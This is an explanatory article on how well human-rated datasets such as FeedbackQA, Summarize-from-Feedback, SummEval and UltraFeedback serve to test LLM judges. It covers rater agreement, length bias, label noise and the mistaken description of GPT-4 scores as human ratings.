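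A small experiment by Li and colleagues helps explain why agreement isn't higher, though they ran it to test whether explanations help users decide if an answer is acceptable. They had two new crowd workers label each of 60 rated answers under each of four conditions, with different workers for each condition. In one condition, workers saw only the question and answer. In the other three, they also saw either a computer-generated summary of the answer, an explanation from a model trained on FeedbackQA, or an explanation by a person. The researchers merged "acceptable" and "could be improved" into "partially correct", which left three labels. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which compares rankings.

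| Shown with the answer | Chose the original label | Correlation between the two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 0.31 |
| Summary by a model | 74% | 0.30 |
| Explanation by a model | 82% | 0.71 |
| Explanation by a person | 88% | 0.80 |

Workers who saw only the question and answer chose a different label from the original in almost a third of cases, even though there were only three labels. The correlation of 0.31 is uncertain, since with 60 items the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.52. But even the top of that range is well below the interval for human-written explanations, about 0.69 to 0.88.

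The improvement with explanations does not mean that workers became better at judging answers, because people had written the explanations to justify a label. One that starts "This information does not answer the question" more or less reveals the label. The summaries are a good control because they gave workers more to read but no opinion about the answer. They raised accuracy a little but did not raise agreement, which rose when workers had read the same verdict in an explanation.

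This suggests that a bare label is a poor record of what the rater thought. Two people can read the same answer and notice different faults, or disagree about how serious a fault is. Once they know which fault a rater had in mind, they mostly choose the same label. An LLM judge usually isn't told which fault that was, so some of its disagreements with the target will come from weighing the faults differently rather than from misreading the answer.

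It is less clear why the workers' correlation was 0.31 in the experiment but 0.563 in the training set. Merging two labels removes some distinctions that raters might have agreed on, and the two figures are different kinds of correlation. The original raters also had to write a reason for every label, which may have made them read more carefully.

### How the tutorial reached 0.843

Roucher took the moderate correlation between the two raters as a sign of noise and considered either averaging their ratings or keeping only the items on which they agreed. For the tutorial, Roucher kept only those items and drew equal numbers for each label, which gave 28 items. On these, the new prompt raised the judge's correlation from 0.567 to 0.843. Both the filtering and the equal numbers affect how high a judge can score.

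Keeping only the items where both raters agree makes the targets more reliable. If each rater independently picks the right label 70% of the time and each of the three wrong labels 10% of the time, both are right on 49% of items and both pick the same wrong label on 3%. When they agree, the label is right 94% of the time (0.49/0.52), compared with 70% for a single rater. A good judge is marked wrong because of a bad label far less often on the filtered items, which are probably also easier to grade.

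He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much difference this can make. They reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe code changes. Six people had rated how well each message described what had changed. GPT-4's agreement with the median rating (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41 over all the messages, 0.87 over the 34 that all six people had rated identically, and 0.15 over the 180 on which they disagreed most.

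Filtering doesn't always raise a judge's alpha. The same people also rated how well each message explained why the programmer had made the change. For those ratings, GPT-4's alpha was 0.75 across all the messages but 0.58 across the unanimous ones. Newer models did worse on the unanimous messages, with an alpha of 0.04 for GPT-5.5 and −0.03 for Claude Opus 4.8. He et al. attribute the newer models' low alphas to skewed scores. When most of the target scores are the same, a judge has little variation to match, and a few errors can sharply lower alpha.

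Roucher's equal sampling avoids that problem by spreading the targets evenly over the scale. The spread affects the correlation even if the judge's errors stay the same size. Suppose a judge's grade is the target plus a random error with a variance of 1. If the targets have variance $V$, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+1}}$$

With equal numbers of 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s, $V$ is 1.25 and $r$ is about 0.75. If 10% of the answers were bad, 40% could be improved, 40% were acceptable and 10% were excellent, $V$ would be 0.65 and $r$ for the same judge would be about 0.63. These shares are invented, and Roucher doesn't report the real ones. If most of the answers the raters agreed on were excellent or bad, equal sampling would lower the correlation instead. Either way, the 28 items don't have the mix of answers that the retriever produced.

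Filtering also raises the human agreement against which the judge is compared. The two raters' correlation on the 28 items is exactly 1 because Roucher selected items on which they agreed. The judge's 0.843 is lower, but 1 is an unfairly high standard, since no third person would match the two raters every time. A fair comparison needs a rater whose ratings weren't used to choose the items. He et al. had six raters, so they sorted the commit messages by three people's ratings and used the other three people's for the comparison.

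The confidence intervals are wide. The usual method converts a correlation $r$ into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.2 for 28 items. For the second prompt, $z$ is 1.231, and subtracting and adding 1.96 standard errors gives 0.839 and 1.623. Converted back, these are correlations of 0.69 and 0.93. For the first prompt, $z$ is 0.643, which gives the range of 0.25 to 0.78 mentioned earlier.

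The two intervals overlap slightly, but the improvement is probably real for items like these. The difference of 0.59 in $z$ would be about 2.1 standard errors if the prompts had been tested on separate samples. They were tested on the same items, which usually makes the comparison more precise. However, Roucher also tried adding worked examples to the prompt and dropped them because the results didn't improve. A prompt chosen by its score on the test items tends to score higher on them than it would on new items.

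The test also can't show which change to the prompt helped, because Roucher tested them all at once. Along with the written evaluation and the four described points, he added a joking promise of 100 H100s (expensive AI chips) for a correct rating. Zhao and colleagues later adapted the first prompt for their test on FeedbackQA, so their judges had neither the descriptions nor the written evaluation.

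Roucher suggests that about 30 human-rated examples are enough to get a good idea of how well a judge performs. With 30 items, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.85. A sample of that size can distinguish a decent judge from a useless one, but it is rarely large enough to show which of two decent judges is better.

### One label for several faults

In FeedbackQA, the label "could be improved" covers both clumsy writing and failure to answer the question. Li and colleagues print two workers' explanations for choosing it. One wrote that the passage answered the question but had poor grammar and an unnecessary "yes". The other wrote that the passage described some of the risks of being online but not how to protect against them, which was what the question asked. Both ratings become a 2 when a researcher converts the labels to numbers.

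The researchers also read 100 of the explanations and sorted them by content. Explanations for excellent and acceptable passages mostly pointed to useful content. Those for passages that could be improved mentioned useful, wrong and missing parts, and those for bad passages mostly mentioned wrong or missing parts. A low rating can therefore mean that a passage was off topic or relevant but incomplete. If a judge were good at spotting irrelevant passages but bad at noticing omissions, its overall correlation would not reveal this.

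The two middle labels are especially hard to separate, since an answer can be acceptable and still have room for improvement. For example, Roucher's second prompt describes a 3 as "mostly helpful: provides support, but still could be improved", although "could be improved" is the workers' label for a 2. A judge that follows the prompt closely will score some of the workers' 2s as 3s.

Rating each criterion separately can expose weaknesses in a judge that a single label hides. In *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of AI answers to public health questions, two reviewers and an LLM judge graded 100 answers. The judge agreed with the reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other on completeness and on faithfulness. On factual consistency, however, its kappa with the reviewers was near zero, well below their kappa with each other. The researchers left factual consistency out of their later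 analysis, although they consider it critical for public health.

FeedbackQA is a particularly poor test of whether a judge can detect false claims. The passages came from official websites, so most were presumably accurate when the researchers copied them, and raters had little reason to check. Roucher suggests another prompt, in which an answer earns one point each for being related to the question, being clear and precise, being true, and offering additional resources. On FeedbackQA, nearly every passage would earn the point for being true, even those that answer a different question.

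The workers do not seem to have rewarded length. Zhao and colleagues looked for common patterns in 14 sets of grades for FeedbackQA: ten from LLM judges, two from human raters, and two from simple programs that respond to length or to certain words. On the pattern that followed length, the length program had a weight of 0.74, while the two raters had weights of 0.08 and 0.06. A word count would apparently predict FeedbackQA's ratings poorly, whereas a simple count of edits predicts ASSET's meaning ratings fairly well.

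In the same analysis, Zhao and colleagues interpret the strongest pattern as the true quality of the answers. However, both human raters had weights of 0.34 on it, while five of the ten LLM judges had higher weights, up to 0.80 for Mistral-7B. The pattern may therefore largely reflect what these five judges look for, which overlaps only partly with what the raters looked for.

Researchers can use the written explanations to investigate such differences. Roucher prints a rater's explanation next to the judge's for a few answers on which they disagree. A researcher could also sort the explanations by the fault they mention, then report the judge's results separately for irrelevant and incomplete passages. That would take some work, but it couldn't be done with ASSET, which has no explanations.

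### Search results from 2020 and 2021

LLM judges now mostly grade answers that a language model wrote for a particular question. FeedbackQA instead uses passages from web pages written for the general public, which a retriever sometimes matched with the wrong question. A modern chatbot asked about travel restrictions seldom explains airlines' rules about sick passengers. Its mistakes are more often invented details or missing caveats in an on-topic answer. A judge can do well on FeedbackQA by recognising off-topic passages and still be poor at finding those mistakes.

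The "answers" also have an unusual format, because McGill-NLP's loading script builds each one by joining the web page's title, the section headings and the passage. A heading may clarify the passage for a judge, and on a page of frequently asked questions it may repeat the question. But a judge could also mark the text down for reading like a web page instead of a direct reply. Workers saw two passages for the same question, so a mediocre one may have looked better next to an irrelevant one, while a judge that grades each passage alone can't make that comparison.

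FeedbackQA's questions are easier in some ways than those real users ask. The people who wrote them had a passage in front of them, so each question has an answer somewhere on the website and may share some of its wording. People with real problems who visit a health website ask vague questions, combine several questions in one, or start from a false belief. The raters hadn't asked the questions themselves, so they could judge whether a passage looked helpful but not whether it had helped them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method only simulates a system in public use.

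The passages also contain rules and advice from 2020 and 2021, such as travel restrictions, an Australian pandemic visa, and WHO advice against routine glove use in public. A rater at the time could reasonably call a passage excellent because it stated the current rule clearly. An LLM judge with newer information might give the same passage a low grade because the rule has since ended. That grade would be right if someone asked the question today, but the test would count it as an error.

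Such errors are more likely because each item in the loaded data has only a question, an answer and the feedback, with no date or separate source field. For example, whether students can work in aged care depends on the country. Li and colleagues' retriever searched one source at a time, but a judge has to work out from the text whose rules apply. Telling the judge in the prompt that the passages are official pandemic guidance from those years would help with the dates, but neither of Roucher's prompts does this, nor does Zhao and colleagues' version.

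## What does Summarize-from-Feedback measure, and where is it weak?

In Summarize-from-Feedback, trained labelers chose which of two short summaries of a Reddit post they preferred, and rated single summaries from 1 to 7. OpenAI collected the data in 2020. The labelers had far more training than the crowd workers who rated ASSET and FeedbackQA. However, most pairs have only one labeler's choice, and the labelers tended to favour longer summaries.

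### Why OpenAI collected the preferences

At the time, summarisation models mostly learned by imitating summaries that people had written, and researchers scored them with ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to train a model directly on people's opinions of quality. They couldn't ask a person about every summary the model tried during training, so they first trained a reward model, a program that gives each summary a score $r$. For two summaries A and B of the same post, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

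$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores so that this probability is high for the summaries that labelers chose. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so labelers can compare summaries without rating each one. The researchers then trained a summarisation model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labelers in an earlier attempt preferred sentences copied straight from the source, because the researchers had asked them only to ensure accuracy. Models trained on 60,000 of these labels learned to copy. For the 2020 project, OpenAI therefore hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, and kept checking whether their choices matched the researchers' own.

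### Two tests in one download

The first part of the release has 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each record holds the post, the two summaries, the name of the model that wrote each one, and the labeler's choice and anonymous ID. An LLM judge reads the same post and summaries and picks one, and its accuracy is how often it picks the summary the labeler chose.

In the second part, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, accuracy, coverage and coherence. They rated summaries of Reddit posts and of news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a collection that pairs each article with the bullet-point highlights from the news site. Here the judge grades one summary at a time, and its grades are compared with the labelers' ratings by mean absolute error or correlation.

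A judge can do well on one part and badly on the other, for example by usually picking the better of two summaries but grading all summaries too generously. A paper that reports a result on "Summarize-from-Feedback" should therefore say which part it used.

Results on Summarize-from-Feedback should also be reported with the number of comparisons used. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated OpenAI's experiment with the released data and found 92,858 comparisons in the training split alone. The validation split has 241 different pairings of models, compared with 47 in the training split, and includes a few batches of news summaries. Stiennon and colleagues write in their notes on the files that the later batches were mainly for evaluation, which may explain the difference.

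Accuracy also depends on which batch is tested. The largest reward model that Huang and colleagues trained, with 6.9 billion parameters, matched the labelers on 68.9% of the Reddit validation pairs overall, but on 63.4% to 77.1% in single batches. An LLM judge tested on a few hundred pairs from one batch could likewise score several points above or below its overall accuracy.

### Whose idea of a good summary?

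Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing the best possible summary, "according to our judgments", in fewer than 48 tokens (pieces of words, roughly 35 words in total). They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. The labelers' instructions list six qualities, roughly in order of weight: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity and matching its style. The instructions give no fixed rules for trading one quality against another. Labelers were supposed to learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

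New labelers first completed a paid trial on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Afterwards, the researchers answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the worst performers.

A judge that matches these labels therefore agrees with people who had learned to agree with a small team at OpenAI. This standard is more consistent than the untrained opinions of 80 people would have been, but narrower than the phrase "human preferences" suggests.

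Before seeing the post, labelers also read each summary alone and wrote down what they took it to mean, a step that a typical judge prompt leaves out. In one record, a driver asks how to prove that the other car was speeding when it hit theirs. A model's summary runs the damage and the speeding together, and the labeler wrote, "Was the accident caused by driving fast." An LLM judge that reads the post first may miss that the summary is unclear, because the post already explains what happened. Researchers could copy the labelers' step by having the judge interpret the summary separately, without the post.

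The 1–7 ratings follow a written rubric that is strict about accuracy. A summary with any statement the post doesn't support, "no matter how small", can get at most 5, and one substantial unsupported statement lowers it to 4. A judge given only the 1–7 scale, without the rubric, might well give a 6 to a summary with a small error.

Accuracy here means agreement with the source, whether or not a statement is true. In one news record, the highlights put Newcastle United 13th in the football table, a ranking the article never mentions. The labeler wrote "13th??" and gave the summary 5 for accuracy. A judge that had learned the league table in training might not penalize the claim.

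A summary can also be accurate because it contains almost no information. In one post, a woman writes that she forgot to give her boss the schedule from her second job. One of the summaries was just the post's title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?" The labeler rated it 7 for accuracy, 7 for coherence, 3 for coverage and 2 overall. Averaging the four ratings would give the summary a decent score of 4.75, even though the labeler thought it was poor.

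Across the models that Stiennon and colleagues tested, overall quality varied mostly with coverage, and every model scored high on coherence. A predictor that always answered 7 would probably have a small error on coherence, so a judge's low error there means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

Even the overall and coverage ratings are somewhat arbitrary. For a post about a boyfriend who neglects his studies for a video game, two summaries are nearly identical, except that one begins with "Help!". That one got 6 for coverage and the other got 5, a difference no judge could predict by reading more carefully.

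### How often do people choose the same summary?

Stiennon and colleagues report several agreement rates, and similar rates sometimes come from quite different comparisons. All the rates exclude pairs on which either person had no preference. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Who is compared | On which pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers | Both summaries by one 1.3-billion-parameter model | 77% |
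| Researchers with each other | The same kind of pair | 73% |
| Labelers with researchers | Training data as a whole (estimate) | 73% |
| Labelers with each other | Training data as a whole | 72% |
| Majority of three labelers with researchers | Training pairs with enough labels | 77%, up from 72% for one labeler |
| Researchers with each other | Hardest pairs | About 65% |
| Researchers with each other | Easiest pairs | About 80% |
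| Researchers with each other | Pairs they had discussed | About 95% |

The first two rows are the ones in the paper's main text. In them, labelers agreed with the researchers 4 points more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The two rates have standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points and could easily be chance. Both rows also cover only one model's summaries, which the researchers chose because they had labelled more of those pairs themselves. For the training data as a whole, 73% is the better estimate of how often a labeler agreed with the researchers.

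The hardest pairs to judge were two summaries from the same model, which had been trained on human feedback and set to vary its wording. On these pairs, the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time, and the least proficient labelers agreed with the researchers about as often. In the easiest pairs, one summary came from a model trained by imitation and the other was written by the poster. The best labelers agreed with the researchers on these about 85% of the time.

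Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, presumably because two labelers could outvote one person's careless choice. Most pairs have only one label, though, because the researchers preferred to cover more pairs. That was probably right for training, but it means that even a perfect judge would disagree with a sizable share of the labels.

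Agreement may have reached 95% after discussion because one person had usually missed something and changed their mind once a colleague pointed it out. But people who discuss a disagreement also give way to each other, and the answer they agree on isn't always right. The rise resembles the one in FeedbackQA, where workers who had read an explanation agreed much more often than those who hadn't.

Labelers would probably disagree about some pairs however much they discussed them. In a post about wedding planning, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will cry while trying on dresses in front of her future mother-in-law. She also has trouble getting her bridesmaids together. Summary A mentions both problems but says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. Summary B is accurate but mentions only the fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law.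 Four labelers chose A and three chose B. Stiennon and colleagues picked this pair to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't typical. But if only one labeler had compared the summaries, the dataset would have recorded that person's choice as correct, whichever it was.

Researchers can identify many of the doubtful pairs, because labelers gave their choice on a nine-point scale. Huang and colleagues read this number as confidence and were puzzled that their reward models did well on pairs with a "confidence" of 1. The likely explanation is that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, which is how Stiennon and colleagues describe it. A 1 is then as confident as a 9, and 5 means no preference. No pairs with a 5 appear in Huang and colleagues' results, and the accuracy of their largest model fits this reading:

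| Labeler's preference | Accuracy when the first summary won | Accuracy when the second won |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest (1 or 9) | 79.5% | 76.5% |
| 2 or 8 | 71.8% | 70.4% |
| 3 or 7 | 67.4% | 65.5% |
| Weakest (4 or 6) | 58.9% | 58.1% |

Filtering out the low numbers to remove uncertain labels would therefore discard some of the most certain ones. A better filter uses the distance from 5. Reporting a judge's accuracy at each distance would be more useful still, since a judge that fails on pairs with a strong preference is probably making real mistakes.

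### Longer summaries tend to win

OpenAI's account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, acknowledges that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models learned to write as much as the limit allowed. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because within a 48-token limit a few more words may make room for another important fact, and the instructions put essence above brevity.

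To separate length from other qualities, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the preferences. It predicts a labeler's choice from two things, which models (or people) wrote the summaries and how their lengths compare:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = q_A - q_B + b\,\ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

Here $L$ is a summary's length, $q$ is the fitted quality of whoever wrote it, and $b$ is the strength of the length effect. The last term is zero when the two summaries are equally long, so the other terms give the preference expected at equal length.

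Labelers preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the posters' own about 70% of the time, or about 65% after controlling for length. In the same analysis, length accounts for about a third of that model's lead over an equally large model trained only by imitation. The five-point drop and the one-third figure apply to different comparisons, so they don't conflict, and neither measures the share of labels that length decides.

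A more useful figure for testing a judge is how often a rule that always picks the longer summary agrees with the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues calculated this for pairs in which the same model wrote both summaries, so differences in skill between models don't affect it.

| Both summaries by | Rule "pick the longer" matches a labeler | Two labelers match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B imitation model, Reddit | 54.4% | 68.6% |
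| 6.7B imitation model, Reddit | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B human feedback model, Reddit | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B imitation model, news | 62.4% | 66.9% |

On Reddit posts, the rule beats chance by only 4 to 7 points. On news, it comes within 5 points of the agreement between two labelers, which has a standard error of 4.3 points. A judge with 62% accuracy on the news comparisons may just be applying the rule without reading the summaries.

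A judge that reads the summaries can also gain accuracy by favoring longer ones. Suppose it sees a clear difference in half of the pairs and matches the labeler on 80% of those. If it guesses on the other half, its overall accuracy is 65%. If it picks the longer summary instead, and the longer one wins 57% of those pairs, its accuracy rises to 68.5%. With the news figure of 62%, it reaches 71%. (The 80% and the even split are invented.) This gain of 3 to 6 points is about as large as the improvement a paper might report for a new judge method, but the judge is no better at reading the summaries.

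In one experiment, labelers made small changes to improve existing summaries, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which was the edit. The second group preferred the edit 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76.2% when it was shorter. OpenAI's larger reward model preferred the longer edits about as often as people did (89.2%), but the shorter ones less often (66.0%). A researcher can check an LLM judge for a similar weakness by reporting its accuracy on the ordinary comparisons separately for pairs in which the labeler chose the longer summary and pairs in which the labeler chose the shorter one.

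Different instructions might have reduced the labelers' preference for longer summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a later project on summarising novels, used many of the same labelers but told them to judge each summary relative to its length. Given a 100-token summary and a 200-token one, they were to ask which made better use of its tokens. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings. The texts and summaries were different too, so the instructions may not explain the whole change, but OpenAI's instructions probably contributed to the preference for length in Summarize-from-Feedback. A judge that weighs quality per word would lose points on the dataset for a defensible choice.

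### Small models and relationship advice

The model summaries come from language models that were small by the standards of a few years later. The largest models in the training comparisons had 6.7 billion parameters, and only about 7% of the comparisons include a summary by one of them, according to the counts that Stiennon and colleagues give for their final reward model. The other model summaries are by models with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer. About 44% of the comparisons set a model's summary against the poster's own. The news ratings also include summaries by T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google.

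Agreement fell as the summarization models improved. Two labelers agreed on about 71% of summary pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model but only 60% of pairs from its successor trained on human feedback, although the second figure has a standard error of 6 points. ROUGE matched labelers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation models and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the feedback model. As with ASSET, plainly defective texts probably account for some of the agreement.

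The summaries are also short and similar in length. OpenAI kept only posts whose own summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues found summaries of up to 169 tokens in the comparisons, but the median was 32 tokens for the preferred summary and 30 for the other. The posts have at most 512 tokens. Doing well here shows that a judge can compare one or two sentences with a page of text, but not that it can check a long summary of a long report, where a mistake may concern a single figure deep in the text.

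About two thirds of the posts ask for advice on relationships or dating. They are informal, written in the first person, and full of abbreviations, for which OpenAI gave its labelers a glossary. A summary with good coverage should convey the post's purpose, so if the post asks for advice, the summary should normally include the question. A judge that favors neutral, third-person summaries may mark down "What should I do?" as padding, although the labelers treated it as content. The researchers also removed posts on some subjects, such as suicide, so the data can't show how a judge handles them.

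### When the first three sentences beat the reference

On the news articles, labelers gave an average overall rating of 6.23 to the article's first three sentences and 5.54 to the reference summary, which consists of highlights written by journalists. This looks like a failure of the labelers. A judge that applies a more conventional standard of summarising might rate the reference higher and lose points for it.

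Stiennon and colleagues had the same suspicion and checked. Length explains a good deal of the difference, because the three sentences are 50% longer on average. A regression suggests that at the reference's length they would have scored 5.68, still slightly higher than the reference. The researchers then reread the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labelers had rated the three sentences at least 3 points higher. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. Highlights are written for readers who have already seen the headline, and the dataset doesn't include the headlines. The researchers concluded that the labelers' ratings were reasonable, and the evidence supports that conclusion. The weakness is mostly in the references, so showing them to an LLM judge as examples of ideal summaries would probably make the judge worse.

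*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) found the same result in a separate dataset of summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Three experts, who had all written papers or a thesis on summarisation, and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects. The experts rated the first three sentences of an article above the reference summary, by 4.16 to 3.26 on coherence and by 4.14 to 3.77 on relevance.

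The aspects in the two datasets correspond only loosely. SummEval's consistency is close to OpenAI's accuracy. Its relevance resembles OpenAI's coverage, but SummEval's raters also had to penalise redundant and excess information, which OpenAI's coverage rubric doesn't mention. SummEval also separates the grammar of single sentences (fluency) from the structure of the whole summary (coherence), while OpenAI's coherence mainly measures whether the summary is easy to understand on its own.

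The definition of relevance may be one reason why length matters less in SummEval. Stiennon and colleagues list the average length and overall rating of news summaries from ten sources, including the references and the first three sentences. In 42 of the 45 pairs of sources, the source with longer summaries has the higher rating. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is therefore 0.87. In SummEval, the tau between a system's summary length and its expert ratings is 0.16 for relevance and −0.03 for coherence. However, several of the ten sources were models trained to write Reddit summaries, so their news summaries were very short and fairly poor. Nearly all the SummEval systems were trained on news, and their summaries probably differed less in length.

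SummEval's main lesson for testing judges is about the raters. The crowd workers agreed with each other moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, while the experts reached only 0.41 in their first round. The experts then reviewed the scores on which they differed most, with the other experts' scores in view, and their alpha rose to 0.71. But when Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores, the correlation between crowd workers and experts was close to zero.

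Their examples suggest that the crowd workers formed one impression of each summary and used it for all four aspects, which can produce decent agreement among them without measuring any single aspect well. For instance, one factually correct summary contains the stutter "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. OpenAI's procedure guards against this problem better because the researchers compared labelers with themselves as well as with one another.

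SummEval also has a problem with high scores. Fabbri and colleagues list expert ratings for 17 systems, and 12 of them average above 4.8 out of 5 for consistency, so a judge that gave every summary the same high score would do well on that aspect.

Researchers still test LLM judges on both kinds of data. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) proposes a way to assemble a panel of judges and includes Reddit summaries and SummEval in its tests. Studies of SummEval differ in whose ratings they use. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) takes the median of the three experts' ratings as its target and excludes the crowd workers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares 17 open-weight judges with a statistical model of all eight raters, five of whom are crowd workers. The experts and crowd workers hardly agree with each other, so a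 judge's reported agreement with people on SummEval can depend on whose ratings the paper used.

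## What does UltraFeedback measure, if GPT-4 gave the scores?

UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores for 255,864 answers that 17 language models gave to a wide range of instructions. No human ratings went into these scores, so a judge that matches them agrees with GPT-4 as it was in 2023.

Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback because most open-source researchers, unlike large companies, couldn't pay people to compare answers. They wanted large, varied training data and assumed that GPT-4 could imitate human annotators well enough to supply it. They list that assumption among the dataset's limitations.

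### How GPT-4 graded the answers

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 instructions from six existing collections. About 20,000 come from ShareGPT, where users posted their conversations with ChatGPT, and about 10,000 each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, whose instructions were mostly written by language models. The remaining 24,000 or so come from FLAN, a collection of language tasks such as translation, and from two sets of trick questions. Those in TruthfulQA are likely to prompt answers based on common misconceptions, and those in FalseQA rest on a false assumption.

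For each instruction, the researchers drew four models at random from the pool of 17. The pool included GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard alongside small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It also had several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These versions write in a similar style but differ in ability, so style alone is a poorer guide to answer quality.

To vary the answers further, the researchers gave each model a principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty. Under one principle, the model had to end its answer with its confidence as a percentage. A judge that sees only the instruction and the answer may mark down a line like "Confidence: 70%" as clutter, because nothing in the instruction calls for it.

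GPT-4 graded each answer in two ways. It rated four aspects from 1 to 5: instruction following, truthfulness (whether the statements are correct), honesty (whether the answer expresses doubt where it should) and helpfulness. Each prompt covered one aspect, described the five points of the scale and showed all four answers together. For instruction following, 1 means an irrelevant answer, 4 a near match with minor deviations, and 5 an answer that meets every requirement. GPT-4 also gave a reason for each rating. In the second method, it read each answer on its own, wrote a critique in the role of a teacher and then gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

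| Field in the release | Content | Scale | Answers GPT-4 saw at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| `annotations` | A rating and a reason for each aspect | 1–5 | Four |
| `fine-grained_score` | Average of the aspect ratings | 1–5 | Four |
| `critique` | Written feedback | Text | One |
| `overall_score` | The score at the end of the critique | 1–10 | One |

An aspect rating may depend on the other three answers in the prompt, whereas GPT-4 gave the overall score without comparing answers. The two kinds of score are therefore not interchangeable, and a paper that reports a result on UltraFeedback should name the field it used.

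Zhao and colleagues don't name the UltraFeedback score they used in CARE. They describe it as a score from 0 to 10 for overall quality, but neither of UltraFeedback's scales starts at 0. The closest match is `overall_score`, but their reported errors of 0.62 to 0.85 points would be oddly small for it. The same methods are off by 2.0 to 2.6 points on Review-5K, which also uses a 1–10 scale. Zhao and colleagues may have used the average of the aspect ratings instead.

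### Who calls the scores human?

Zhao and colleagues mistakenly state that human raters contributed to the scores. This error affects how to read their results, because CARE's largest gain, a 26.8% reduction in error, is on UltraFeedback.

Other descriptions are less misleading because they label the data as human preferences but also mention a model's role. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as a way to select human preference data and discusses UltraFeedback under the heading "Human Preference Datasets", but correctly explains in the same passage that a language model ranked the answers. Stanford's AIMS Lab files its summaries of Cui and colleagues' ratings under "Human Preference & Alignment", but states on the same page that the ratings came from GPT-4. A repackaged copy of Cui and colleagues'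 data on the website Baselight has "human preference data" in its name, but a note there describes GPT-4 as a proxy for human raters.

Of these, only CARE claims that people supplied some of the scores. But someone who reads only a heading or a file name could easily make the same mistake, because "preference data" can mean choices by people or by AI models. Many copies of UltraFeedback also keep only one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer for each instruction, and those labels don't show whether a person or a model chose.

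### The one comparison with people

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on a small scale. They drew 400 pairs of answers, 100 from UltraFeedback and 100 each from three tests of chatbots: AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. Three university students compared the answers in each pair and recorded a win, a tie or a loss. A judge that picked one of these outcomes at random would match a student 33% of the time.

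| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Majority of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.2% | 60.8% | 59.1% | 68.6% |
| Student 1 | – | 58.1% | 54.7% | 60.3% |
| Student 2 | 58.1% | – | 55.4% | 63.3% |
| Student 3 | 54.7% | 55.4% | – | 62.0% |

GPT-4 matched a single student 59.7% of the time on average, while two students matched each other 56.1% of the time. Cui and colleagues give slightly higher averages for the students because they include each student's agreement with GPT-4. GPT-4 also matched the students' majority more often than any student matched the majority of the other judges. Replacing one student with GPT-4 would therefore not have lowered agreement on these pairs.

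The check is weaker evidence about UltraFeedback itself, because only 100 of the pairs, a quarter of the total, came from it, and the researchers report no separate result for them. If GPT-4 had matched the majority on 68.6% of those pairs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to 78%. The students also compared answers rather than rating them, so the check doesn't show whether people would give an answer the same 1–5 honesty rating, or the same overall score out of 10, as GPT-4 did.

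The figures do allow a rough estimate of what agreement with GPT-4 is worth. Suppose a judge matches GPT-4 on a share $a$ of pairs, and GPT-4 matches people on a share $g$. The judge can differ from GPT-4 only on the remaining $1-a$, so its own agreement with people, $h$, must lie within that distance of $g$:

$$g-(1-a) \;\le\; h \;\le\; g+(1-a)$$

With $g$ at 68.6%, a judge that matches GPT-4 on 80% of pairs could match the majority of people on anywhere from 48.6% to 88.6% of them. A judge that matched GPT-4 on every pair would match the majority on only 68.6%. A high score on UltraFeedback therefore only loosely limits how well a judge agrees with people.

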